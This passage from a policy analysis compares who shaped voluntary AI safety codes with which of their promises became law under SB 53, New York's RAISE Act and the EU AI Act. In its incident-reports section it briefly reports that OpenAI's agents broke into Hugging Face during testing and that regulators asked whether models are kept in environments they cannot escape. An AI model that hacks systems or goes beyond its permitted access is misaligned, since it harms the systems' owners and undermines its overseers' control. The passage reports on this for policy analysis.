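ISED's summary doesn't attribute the requests to named participants, so it is impossible to tell whose arguments prevailed, and some of the changes may have had other causes. But the wording on bias and audits changed in the direction participants had asked for, while the list of subjects hardly changed. Baldridge and Sandhu, in *Uncovering gaps in Canada's Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI*, reviewed the code measure by measure and also concluded that the government had not revised the draft significantly. They noted that the government had dropped specific requirements for human oversight and for a "meaningful explanation" of how a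 system was developed.

The participant list is a poor guide to which subjects the code covers:

- **Copyright.** Five of the entries are arts organisations or joint submissions from them, including the performers' union ACTRA and a joint submission from songwriters and composers. The code has no measure on copyright.
- **Catastrophic risk.** AI Governance and Safety Canada and the Campaign for AI Safety both took part. The code does not mention weapons or loss of control.
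- **Bias.** No national civil-liberties or anti-racism organisation is on the list, although some academics and non-profits that work on AI ethics are. Fairness and equity is nevertheless one of the code's six principles.

The six principles more likely came from the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill Canada's government introduced in June 2022 to regulate the AI systems with the greatest effect on health, safety and human rights. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister, describes the code as aligned with the six principles in the document that accompanied the bill. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (2023) calls the code "a critical bridge" to the legislation.

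This resembles the third explanation, that a statute fixes the scope, but Parliament never passed the bill. The government was putting its own legislative plan into a voluntary text, so the bill is also evidence of the host's agenda. Civil society may have had some influence earlier, since the government said its draft drew on more than a year of discussions about the bill with a broad range of groups.

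Companies did not object to the code's link with the bill. In its *Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED)*, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce asked only that the code remain voluntary and non-binding until the bill became law.

#### How the two texts differ

The White House text is more specific about dangerous capabilities and the protection of model weights, while Canada's is more specific about bias and, unlike the White House text, requires companies to reduce the bias they find. Canada's text also calls for a risk-management framework, monitoring after release and a database of incidents. Ee and colleagues had identified governance, monitoring and incident response as gaps in the White House commitments.

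Canada also separates the duties of companies that develop a system from those of companies that manage its operation. Wang and colleagues later recommended a similar separation, because the White House had asked companies that mostly don't develop models to protect model weights.

Canada's wider consultation may have led to its greater attention to bias, but the comparison can't establish this because the two governments had different plans. Canada was writing mainly for Canadian firms, few of which were building frontier models. Some participants asked the Canadian government to focus on frontier systems to match the American approach, but it declined.

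Copying seems to have played a small part. The Canadian draft mentions the White House commitments and the Hiroshima process, and Baldridge and Sandhu report that critics saw a "striking resemblance" to the American text. Their main example is that both have principles of safety and security. But security isn't one of Canada's six principles, and the distinctive American list of hazards is missing, which would be unlikely if the drafters had been copying.

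The signatories also differ. Pistillo and Stix found that only two of the companies that signed in Seoul, Cohere and IBM, had also signed Canada's code. All seven companies that signed at the White House in July 2023 also signed in Seoul, so none of them had signed Canada's code as of that 2024 count. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had welcomed the planned code in August 2023, according to The Logic's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft welcome Ottawa’s work on voluntary code for generative AI*. None of the three seems to have given a public reason for not signing. Like the G7, the Canadian government published its text without the agreement of the largest developers, which made it easier to include third-party audits.

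### One procedure, four drafts

The successive drafts of the EU code make a cleaner comparison, because the text changed while the law, the convener and the great majority of the participants stayed the same.

Discrimination would score 3 in the first two drafts and about 1 in the third, and it scores 2 in the final code. A stricter reader might give the third draft a 2, since companies still had to assess discrimination in some circumstances. The score would then fall and not recover, although the wording became firmer.

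The list of participants stayed the same while the score changed, so the list can't explain the change. A better measure of the parties would record how much access each one had and when. Google and Microsoft lobbied before the third draft, and civil society protested before the final text. Both events fit the first explanation, in which several parties pressed for different changes.

The other explanations each account for part of the story:

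- **Host's agenda.** The Commission's promise of no "extra burden" fits the lighter third draft, but the same Commission later approved a firmer text.
- **Legal mandate.** The AI Act seems to have kept discrimination in the code without settling how much companies had to do about it.
- **Copying.** The chairs' wish to build on companies' existing safety frameworks helps explain why discrimination, which Seoul had left out, lost its place in March.

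In both the Canadian and EU processes, the convener had settled most of the subjects before the wider group saw a draft, and the later arguments mainly affected how much companies had to do. There are exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which the EU chairs added to the list in the second draft.

### When the host chooses both the guests and the subject

Even a perfect match between parties and coverage would not show that the parties caused the coverage. The same host usually chooses both.

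If ten governments each organised their own agreement, five might care most about discrimination, write a clause on it into their first drafts, and then invite civil-rights groups to the talks. The other five might care most about biological weapons, write about those, and invite AI companies and biosecurity experts. Even if the guests changed nothing in the drafts, civil-rights groups would have joined the talks for every agreement with a clause on discrimination and for none of the others.

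The British government chose the risks for the Bletchley Park summit first, and people who worked on catastrophic risk were then obvious participants. Similarly, copyright holders joined the EU process after the AI Act had put copyright on the agenda.

The coverage also influences which companies sign, since they choose what to accept. xAI, for example, accepted only one chapter of the finished EU code.

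A fair test of whether the parties affect the coverage would have a government choose at random which groups to invite. No government has done this, and none is likely to. The next best evidence comes from timing and failed requests. A group's presence can't explain why a subject is covered if the subject was in the draft before the group arrived. When a group attends and asks for a subject that never appears, its presence was not enough to get the subject included.

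Canada provides both kinds of evidence, and both count against the idea that participants strongly influence which risks are covered. The EU code provides the best evidence that participants can influence how deeply a risk is covered. Its provisions on fundamental rights became firmer between March and July 2025, after the protests. The AI Office did not invite a new set of participants in that period, so a change in participants does not explain the firmer provisions, though the protests may not have been the only cause.

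### What chance and copying allow

Seven agreements are very few. The following calculation shows how easily they could produce a pattern by accident.

Suppose civil-society groups commented on three of the seven texts, and exactly three texts require action on bias. There are (7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 35 ways to pick three texts out of seven. If civil-society comment were unrelated to whether a text covers bias, the two sets of three would still match by chance 1 time in 35, or about 3% of the time.

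The White House, Canadian, Hiroshima and EU texts require action on bias, and civil society commented on three of these four and on no others. If three of the seven texts were chosen at random, all three would be among those four in 4 of 35 cases, or about 11%. A perfect match would have been fairly impressive, with a probability of about 3%.

Small changes in classification alter the result:

| How the texts are classified | Texts with civil-society comment | Texts that require action on bias | Probability by chance |
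|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table of scores | Canada, Hiroshima, EU | White House, Canada, Hiroshima, EU | 4 in 35 (11%) |
| White House bias score lowered to 1 | Canada, Hiroshima, EU | Canada, Hiroshima, EU | 1 in 35 (3%) |
| White House and Hiroshima scores lowered to 1; Hiroshima not counted as consulted | Canada, EU | Canada, EU | 1 in 21 (5%) |

The second row has the most striking result but is hard to defend, because a reader who lowers the White House score should lower the Hiroshima score as well. The third row is easier to defend, because the public never got to comment on the Hiroshima list of hazards. But anyone who tries several classifications and reports the best one will eventually find a low probability.

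These calculations also wrongly assume that the seven texts are independent. The G7 governments reused the American list of hazards, including its bias, so the shared part reflects one decision and should count only once as evidence about bias. The G7's additions, such as human rights, are still new evidence.

The two Seoul texts are related as well, since they share a host and eight signatories, and the second cites the first.

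Treating each of these pairs as a single case leaves five cases: the White House and Hiroshima texts together, Canada, Seoul, the EU and the accord. If civil society had a real chance to comment only on the Canadian and EU texts, even a perfect match with the cases that require action on bias would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two cases from five. The actual match is weaker, because three of the five cases require action on bias, and two cases chosen at random would both require it three times in ten.

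Five may still be too many, because the chairs of the EU code used the Hiroshima code as one guide to which risks international texts recognised, and the Canadian drafters had read the White House commitments. The assumption that every arrangement is equally likely is also somewhat artificial, since governments don't choose whom to invite at random. The calculation is useful mainly as a warning that statistics on these agreements can't separate the four explanations.

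### Larger collections of codes

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) compares who wrote AI ethics documents and what they contain across a much larger sample of 112 documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and international bodies wrote 54 of them, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 32 and the private sector 26. Two researchers scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 for an absent topic, 1 for a minor one and 2 for a substantive one.

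| Author | Average number of topics covered, out of 25 | Average score per topic, 0 to 2 | Average length in pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sector | 16.6 | 1.02 | 39 |
| NGOs | 15.5 | 1.02 | 46 |
| Private sector | 12 | 0.76 | 14 |

About three-quarters of the private-sector documents came from a closed process, while about half of the public-sector ones came from a highly participatory one. Documents from less participatory processes tended to cover fewer topics and score lower, but Schiff and colleagues treat these correlations as inconclusive about whether the parties shape the coverage. Private-sector documents were also much shorter, which could account for part of the gap. When the researchers left out topics a document didn't mention, the three sectors had similar average scores, between about 1.5 and 1.63, so companies covered fewer topics but treated them about as fully as the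 other sectors did.

That is roughly what happened in Seoul, where the text was narrow and demanding. But its choice of subjects was almost the reverse of the earlier documents' priorities. Bias and fairness was among the five most prominent topics across all 112 documents, and companies gave it relatively high priority, possibly because it seemed to have technical solutions. Artificial general intelligence and existential threats were among the least discussed. Five years later, the text that sixteen companies signed in Seoul covered severe risks and did not mention bias.

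Companies writing by themselves do not necessarily avoid the topic of bias. The samples cover different companies, and ChatGPT was released between the two samples, but the contrast suggests that the agenda of the time affects coverage more than the type of author does. The study's findings also apply imperfectly to the voluntary commitments, because most of its documents state an organisation's own views and were not negotiated between a government and the companies it wants to influence. The researchers also judged participation only from what each document disclosed, so they may have missed some consultations.

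Older research covers codes of conduct for multinational companies, mostly on labour and the environment. In *Setting new global rules?*, Kolk and van Tulder (2005) review a method they first published with a colleague in 1999. The three applied it to 132 codes written by four types of author, and looked at how specific each code was and how it provided for compliance.

| Author | Codes | Mention child labour | Specific rules throughout | Clear monitoring system |
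|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interest groups, such as consumer groups and trade unions | 13 | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| International organisations | 11 | 18% | 45% | 27% |
| Companies | 84 | 29% | 11% | 24% |
| Business associations | 24 | 29% | 8% | 8% |

Here, who wrote a code predicts its contents quite well. Codes written by business associations were the weakest, which Kolk and van Tulder attribute to a search for the lowest common denominator, because vague statements attract more companies. The Seoul commitments are a partial exception. Sixteen companies accepted a stopping condition, though this was easier because they could set their own thresholds.

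The interest groups' strong result is harder to apply to AI. These groups wrote their own codes as standards for companies to meet, and could be specific without first getting a company's agreement. No civil-society group drafted any of the seven AI texts. Civil-rights groups that comment on a draft by the Commission's experts are in a much weaker position than trade unions that write their own code. The table also has few codes in each category, so 62% of the interest-group codes is only eight documents.

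Kolk and van Tulder also describe a "cascade" of codes. One company adopts a code, often under public pressure, and others adopt comparable ones. Campaigners then ask for more, and the companies revise their codes. This supports the copying explanation, though copies can become stricter if someone keeps pressing. AI companies' safety frameworks spread in a similar way, but several companies later loosened theirs.

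In a third study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry might capture regulation in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues policymakers take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. The sample is small, and the interviews record what experts believe about influence but do not measure its effect on any text.

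Their answers still show that it is hard to separate the host's agenda from the companies' interests. If companies help set a government's agenda before talks begin, their influence will look like the host's own preference. The British government's use of OpenAI's term "frontier AI" may be an example.

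## Which promises became enforceable

The seven companies that made commitments at the White House in July 2023 said they intended them to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. The EU, South Korea and three American states have passed laws that turn some of the promises into legal duties, and President Biden briefly did the same by executive order. A promise counts as enforceable if a public authority or court can order a company to keep it or penalise the company for breaking it.

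| Law or order | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (United States, 2023) | Commerce Department | None in the order itself | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 (EU, 2024) | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
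| Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (California, 2025) | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea, 2024) | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, about $20,000 | In force since January 2026, with at least a year's grace before any fines |

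Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

### Testing for catastrophic risk

Red-teaming was the first promise to gain legal force. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. A company using more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model had to give the Commerce Department its training plans, red-team results and measures for protecting model weights, but the order did not bar it from releasing a model with bad results.

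The Commerce Department proposed a rule on quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that most state bills still refer to the order's computing threshold.

The strongest duty to test is now in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk. South Korea's law requires developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the ministry. The South Korean law's maximum fine is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

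SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires a large developer to describe how it will check whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to publish a summary of the results when it releases the model. The law doesn't prescribe a particular test. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

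SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above 10^26 operations. Companies seldom publish their computing totals, so outsiders can't easily tell how many companies have these duties. Using outside estimates, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) also names Anthropic among the companies that must register under New York's law, which uses the same revenue test.

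Requirements for outside testing have been much harder to pass. CSIS reports that California legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and that New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Developers in both states only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, while Illinois kept the requirement to hire one.

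### Published safety frameworks

Of the voluntary promises, the Seoul commitment on safety frameworks has been most fully written into law. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had already made these frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The legislature therefore made the frameworks compulsory.

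| Subject | Seoul commitments, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds |
| Safeguards | Explain how the company will find and apply them | Describe how the company applies them |
| Stopping | Neither develop nor deploy a model if the risk can't be kept within the thresholds | Describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding on deployment or extensive internal use |
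| Outsiders | Explain how they take part, if at all | Describe the use of outside assessors and report how far they were involved |
| Revisions | Publish changes and the reasons | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days |
| Breach | No penalty | Up to $1 million for failing to follow the company's own framework |

The last row matters most. Suppose a company promises in its framework to withhold any model that could help a novice make a pathogen, then releases one anyway. It would face criticism under the Seoul text, but in California the Attorney General could sue.

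But the law does not require a stopping condition, so the state can enforce one only if a company has written it into its framework. The company can also remove the condition if it publishes the change and a justification. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. In 2026, after SB 53 took effect, several companies loosened their pledges to pause, although the fact that those pledges depended on what competitors did is at least as good an explanation.

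New York's legislators tried to go further. The bill they passed in June 2025 would have prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already negotiated changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that repealed and replaced the original article, New York State Senate records show.

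Much of the RAISE Act's new wording came from California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but not the release of a dangerous model.

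New York is still setting up oversight and enforcement of its RAISE Act. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office made the hire in September. EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November and that developers have until 1 January to register.

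#### What signing the EU code changes

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice face no separate legal penalty for breaking it. The fines are for breaching the AI Act, which imposes the same duties on companies that have not signed, such as Meta. Following the code helps a signatory show that it complies with the Act but does not conclusively prove it. The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

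Signing the code therefore changes how a company shows compliance more than what it is required to do. If asked how it protects its model weights, a signatory has already accepted a standard, which is defending against a described type of attacker, and the Commission can compare its practice with that standard. A company that has not signed can argue for a different standard, but it has to justify that standard from scratch.

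Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Security of model weights

In 2023 the companies promised to protect "unreleased model weights" with cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. SB 53 uses the same phrase and requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect these weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. Wang and colleagues found that most White House signatories could document little on this subject, so compulsory publication should at least make more information available.

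It may not produce much more, because SB 53 lets developers redact whatever they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A reader of the public document might learn that a company restricts staff access but not how many people still have it.

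Article 55 of the AI Act requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure, which the EU code defines more concretely. A Californian developer that honestly describes weak security practices and follows them would probably not break SB 53, but the same practices could breach Article 55.

Another gap is in the reporting of stolen weights. In California, a developer has to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to CSIS.

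### Incident reports

The voluntary texts mostly asked companies to share information on incidents with one another, with governments and sometimes with the public. The laws require them only to report incidents to an authority. In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the office will publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

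SB 53's definition of an incident proved too narrow within a year. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight, but only if the harm comes from a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

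Legislators had narrowed the definition on purpose. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed risk assessments of models in internal use from the public disclosures. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, argues that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his stricter bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

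The same break-ins became the first test of the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the first requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they can't escape.

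Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Neither company has been found in breach.

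Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to the break-ins, because it exempts research and both sets happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Both companies signed the EU code, which asks for sandboxes and risk assessment while a model is still in development. If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot enforce that part of the code, and it remains a voluntary promise even though a law backs the rest.

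### Labels on AI-generated content

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 closely matches the White House commitment on watermarks that companies made in 2023. The Act requires large providers of generative AI to embed their name and the system's name and version in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting their own content. Neither the commitment nor the Act covers text.

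That overlap suggests borrowing, but legislators could instead have started from similar technical standards that industry groups were developing at the time. The Attorney General and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. AB 853, which Center Forward (2026) lists among California's more targeted AI measures, moved the law's start from January to August 2026 and added duties that take effect later for large online platforms and makers of recording devices.

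In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark generated content, including text, so that software can detect it. The duty began in August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market. South Korea requires labels too, with clearer notices for deepfakes.

Companies had little reason to oppose labeling requirements, because watermarking was the White House commitment they could document best and labeling doesn't delay a product's release.

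### Action on bias

The frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require testing for discrimination. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts New York's RAISE Act, which targets catastrophic harm, with most state AI laws, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Those other laws usually regulate a specific use of AI, such as hiring, and place duties on the employer or the seller of the tool.

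| Law | Origin | Duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Civil Rights Act, Title VII | 1964 | Employers may not discriminate, with or without software | In force, with less federal action on unintended discrimination |
| New York City Local Law 144 | 2021 | Yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, with a published summary; fines of up to $1,500 per violation | Enforced since July 2023 |
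| AI Act, rules on high-risk uses | Proposed in 2021 | Examine training data for bias and reduce it in uses such as hiring and credit; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone most of these rules to December 2027 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | 2024 | Originally, reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions on jobs, housing and loans | Postponed in 2025, then replaced by a narrower law that starts in 2027 |
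| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment | 2024 | Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating | In force since January 2026 |

These laws probably owe little to the voluntary texts. New York City's audit rule and the proposal for the AI Act appeared two years before the White House commitments, and American employment law is decades older. The Colorado and Illinois laws came later, but they cover decisions about particular people, whereas the White House text covers only frontier models. Colorado's law also uses the term "consequential decisions", which appears in none of the voluntary texts.

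The job applicants whose experience Vice President Harris heard about in July 2023 have some legal protection from the law on employers, not from the companies' promise to red-team for bias. The EU code is a partial exception, since a signatory with a systemic-risk model must at least consider discrimination, and that assessment has a legal basis in Article 55.

These duties are also politically vulnerable. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give less priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, he criticised Colorado's, arguing that it could force models to produce false results.

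### Attempts to pre-empt the states

Congress could cancel most of the American duties by passing a law that overrides (pre-empts) them. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Trump's December 2025 order then set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would replace existing and future state AI laws.

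An executive order can't repeal a state statute. In November, California was still implementing SB 53, and New York was preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California to influence other governments through its early choices, such as which companies to include and how detailed the frameworks should be.

SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. That standard can be a law or a guidance document. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then breaks it violates SB 53, so California could enforce a federal guideline that has no penalty of its own.

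Another clause has the opposite effect, because it makes SB 53 inapplicable where the law strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company with a confidential federal testing agreement might argue that the agreement bars it from publishing some of what California requires.

### Promises that bind without new legislation

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable through laws that have nothing to do with AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, meaning claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. For years it brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor, a voluntary privacy scheme between the EU and the United States.

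A similar case over AI commitments would depend largely on their wording. If a company advertised that it had met the Seoul commitments but had never published a safety framework, the FTC could compare a clear claim with a clear fact. It would struggle to prove that a company had broken the White House promise to give "significant attention" to bias, because almost any amount of attention might count. Many commitments are also promises about the future, and a company that meant to keep one when it signed has a defence.

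The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over any of the voluntary safety commitments. It usually starts by ordering a company to stop, with fines if the company disobeys. The current administration has shown limited interest in such cases. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called for a review of earlier FTC actions that might burden AI innovation, and in December 2025 the agency set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

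SB 53 applies the same idea more directly by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own framework, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. The Attorney General doesn't need to show that any consumer relied on the statement.

State laws on unfair business practices are broader. California's lets prosecutors sue, as well as private parties who have lost money or property. On 12 November 2026 a group of non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under these laws in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The non-profits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' warnings that the technology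 could threaten humanity.

In early December the case was three weeks old, too recent to show whether this route works. The plaintiffs must first show that they suffered the kind of loss the law requires. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by ruling that an organisation can sue if it diverted staff time to counter the practice it complains about. The plaintiffs are also seeking a far more drastic remedy than an order to keep a particular promise. A narrower suit, over one commitment that a company had advertised and ignored, would better test whether the voluntary commitments can be enforced.

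A contract can also bind a company, but usually only the other party can enforce it. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026 to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluate their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. A member of the public who thinks a company has cut a test short can't normally enforce an agreement of this kind. A business customer could write a safety commitment into its own purchase contract, and could then claim damages or cancel if the company broke it.

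Investors have a separate legal route, because companies that sell shares must not mislead them about important facts. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. A company that told shareholders it followed its safety framework while ignoring it might face a similar claim. But courts tend to dismiss suits over general statements of good intentions, and many of the voluntary commitments are statements of that kind.

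Precise promises are easier to enforce than vague ones under deception, contract and securities law, but none of these laws requires a company to make a promise.

### Whether the parties predict enforceability

Broad participation does not seem to explain which promises became enforceable. The Canadian and EU codes had the broadest participation, but Canada's code has no legal force because the bill behind it never passed, and the EU code is backed by a law that came first and called for the code. The Seoul commitments, which no civil-society group is known to have helped write, became the model for laws in three states. CSIS thinks the commitments' light touch probably reflects negotiation with AI firms in the weeks before the summit.

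The opposite theory, that companies keep their promises from becoming law, is not much stronger. Companies helped put together the White House text, and parts of it were in an executive order three months later.

A willing legislature explains more. Congress and the California legislature could draw on the same voluntary texts from the same companies, but only California passed a frontier law. This explanation would be circular if the only evidence of willingness were that a law passed, but there is some independent evidence. Senator Scott Wiener had already carried SB 1047 through the legislature, and after vetoing it Newsom commissioned a study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 based on the study's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill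 Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

Precisely worded promises are also easier to turn into law. A statute can more easily require a published framework with listed contents, or a label that names the model, than "significant attention" to bias. But precision isn't enough. The White House text was quite specific about rewarding outsiders who report flaws, yet SB 53 has no such duty. Legislators also left out the Seoul stopping condition, which was about as clear as anything the companies signed.

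California mostly wrote into law promises that the leading companies already kept, or said they kept, and that didn't prevent them from releasing a model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly says that much of SB 53 codifies existing practice. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice passed.

The companies mattered more through their later conduct and lobbying than as negotiators of the voluntary texts. Some experts were also involved in both the EU code and the California report. Yoshua Bengio chaired a working group on the code, reviewed a draft of the report and supported SB 1047. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the code and co-wrote the report. CSIS therefore describes the rules as evolving together, which makes it harder to say which text produced which law.

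### Whether voluntary texts hasten or delay law

The argument that voluntary commitments hasten law rests mainly on SB 53. California legislators could cite companies' working frameworks to show that the requirement was feasible, and uneven reporting to show that promises weren't enough. A company that already publishes a framework also has less reason to oppose a law that makes its competitors do the same. California's wording spread to New York within months, which IAPP's *The new frontier* calls a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect".

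The contrary view is that a voluntary text gives politicians something to announce and companies a reason to ask for more time. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. The American and Canadian governments both called their 2023 texts a bridge to legislation, but neither national legislature has passed that legislation. The September 2026 accord also mentions codifying its promises in law but gives no date.

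Counting laws can't settle either argument. Congress has failed for years to pass a general privacy law, so it might have done nothing about frontier AI even if the White House had never called the companies in. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He could have made that objection without the Seoul commitments, although the veto looks like delay because it came four months after the summit.

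A narrower version of the delay argument has better support. Voluntary commitments may speed up a modest law and slow down a stricter one, because they show how much regulation companies have already accepted. The bills in both California and New York moved towards that level as they lost audit requirements and higher penalties. Lobbyists would have fought those provisions anyway, but existing practice gave legislators an obvious weaker standard to fall back on.

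The retreat may not be permanent. In September, Hochul said that New York could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", an idea that had fallen out of favour with SB 1047. In December, California's Attorney General and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). The state's proposed Assure Act would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the existing rules to more developers (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). Six companies agreed at the White House in September to hire auditors, which should make it harder for them to argue that audits are unworkable.
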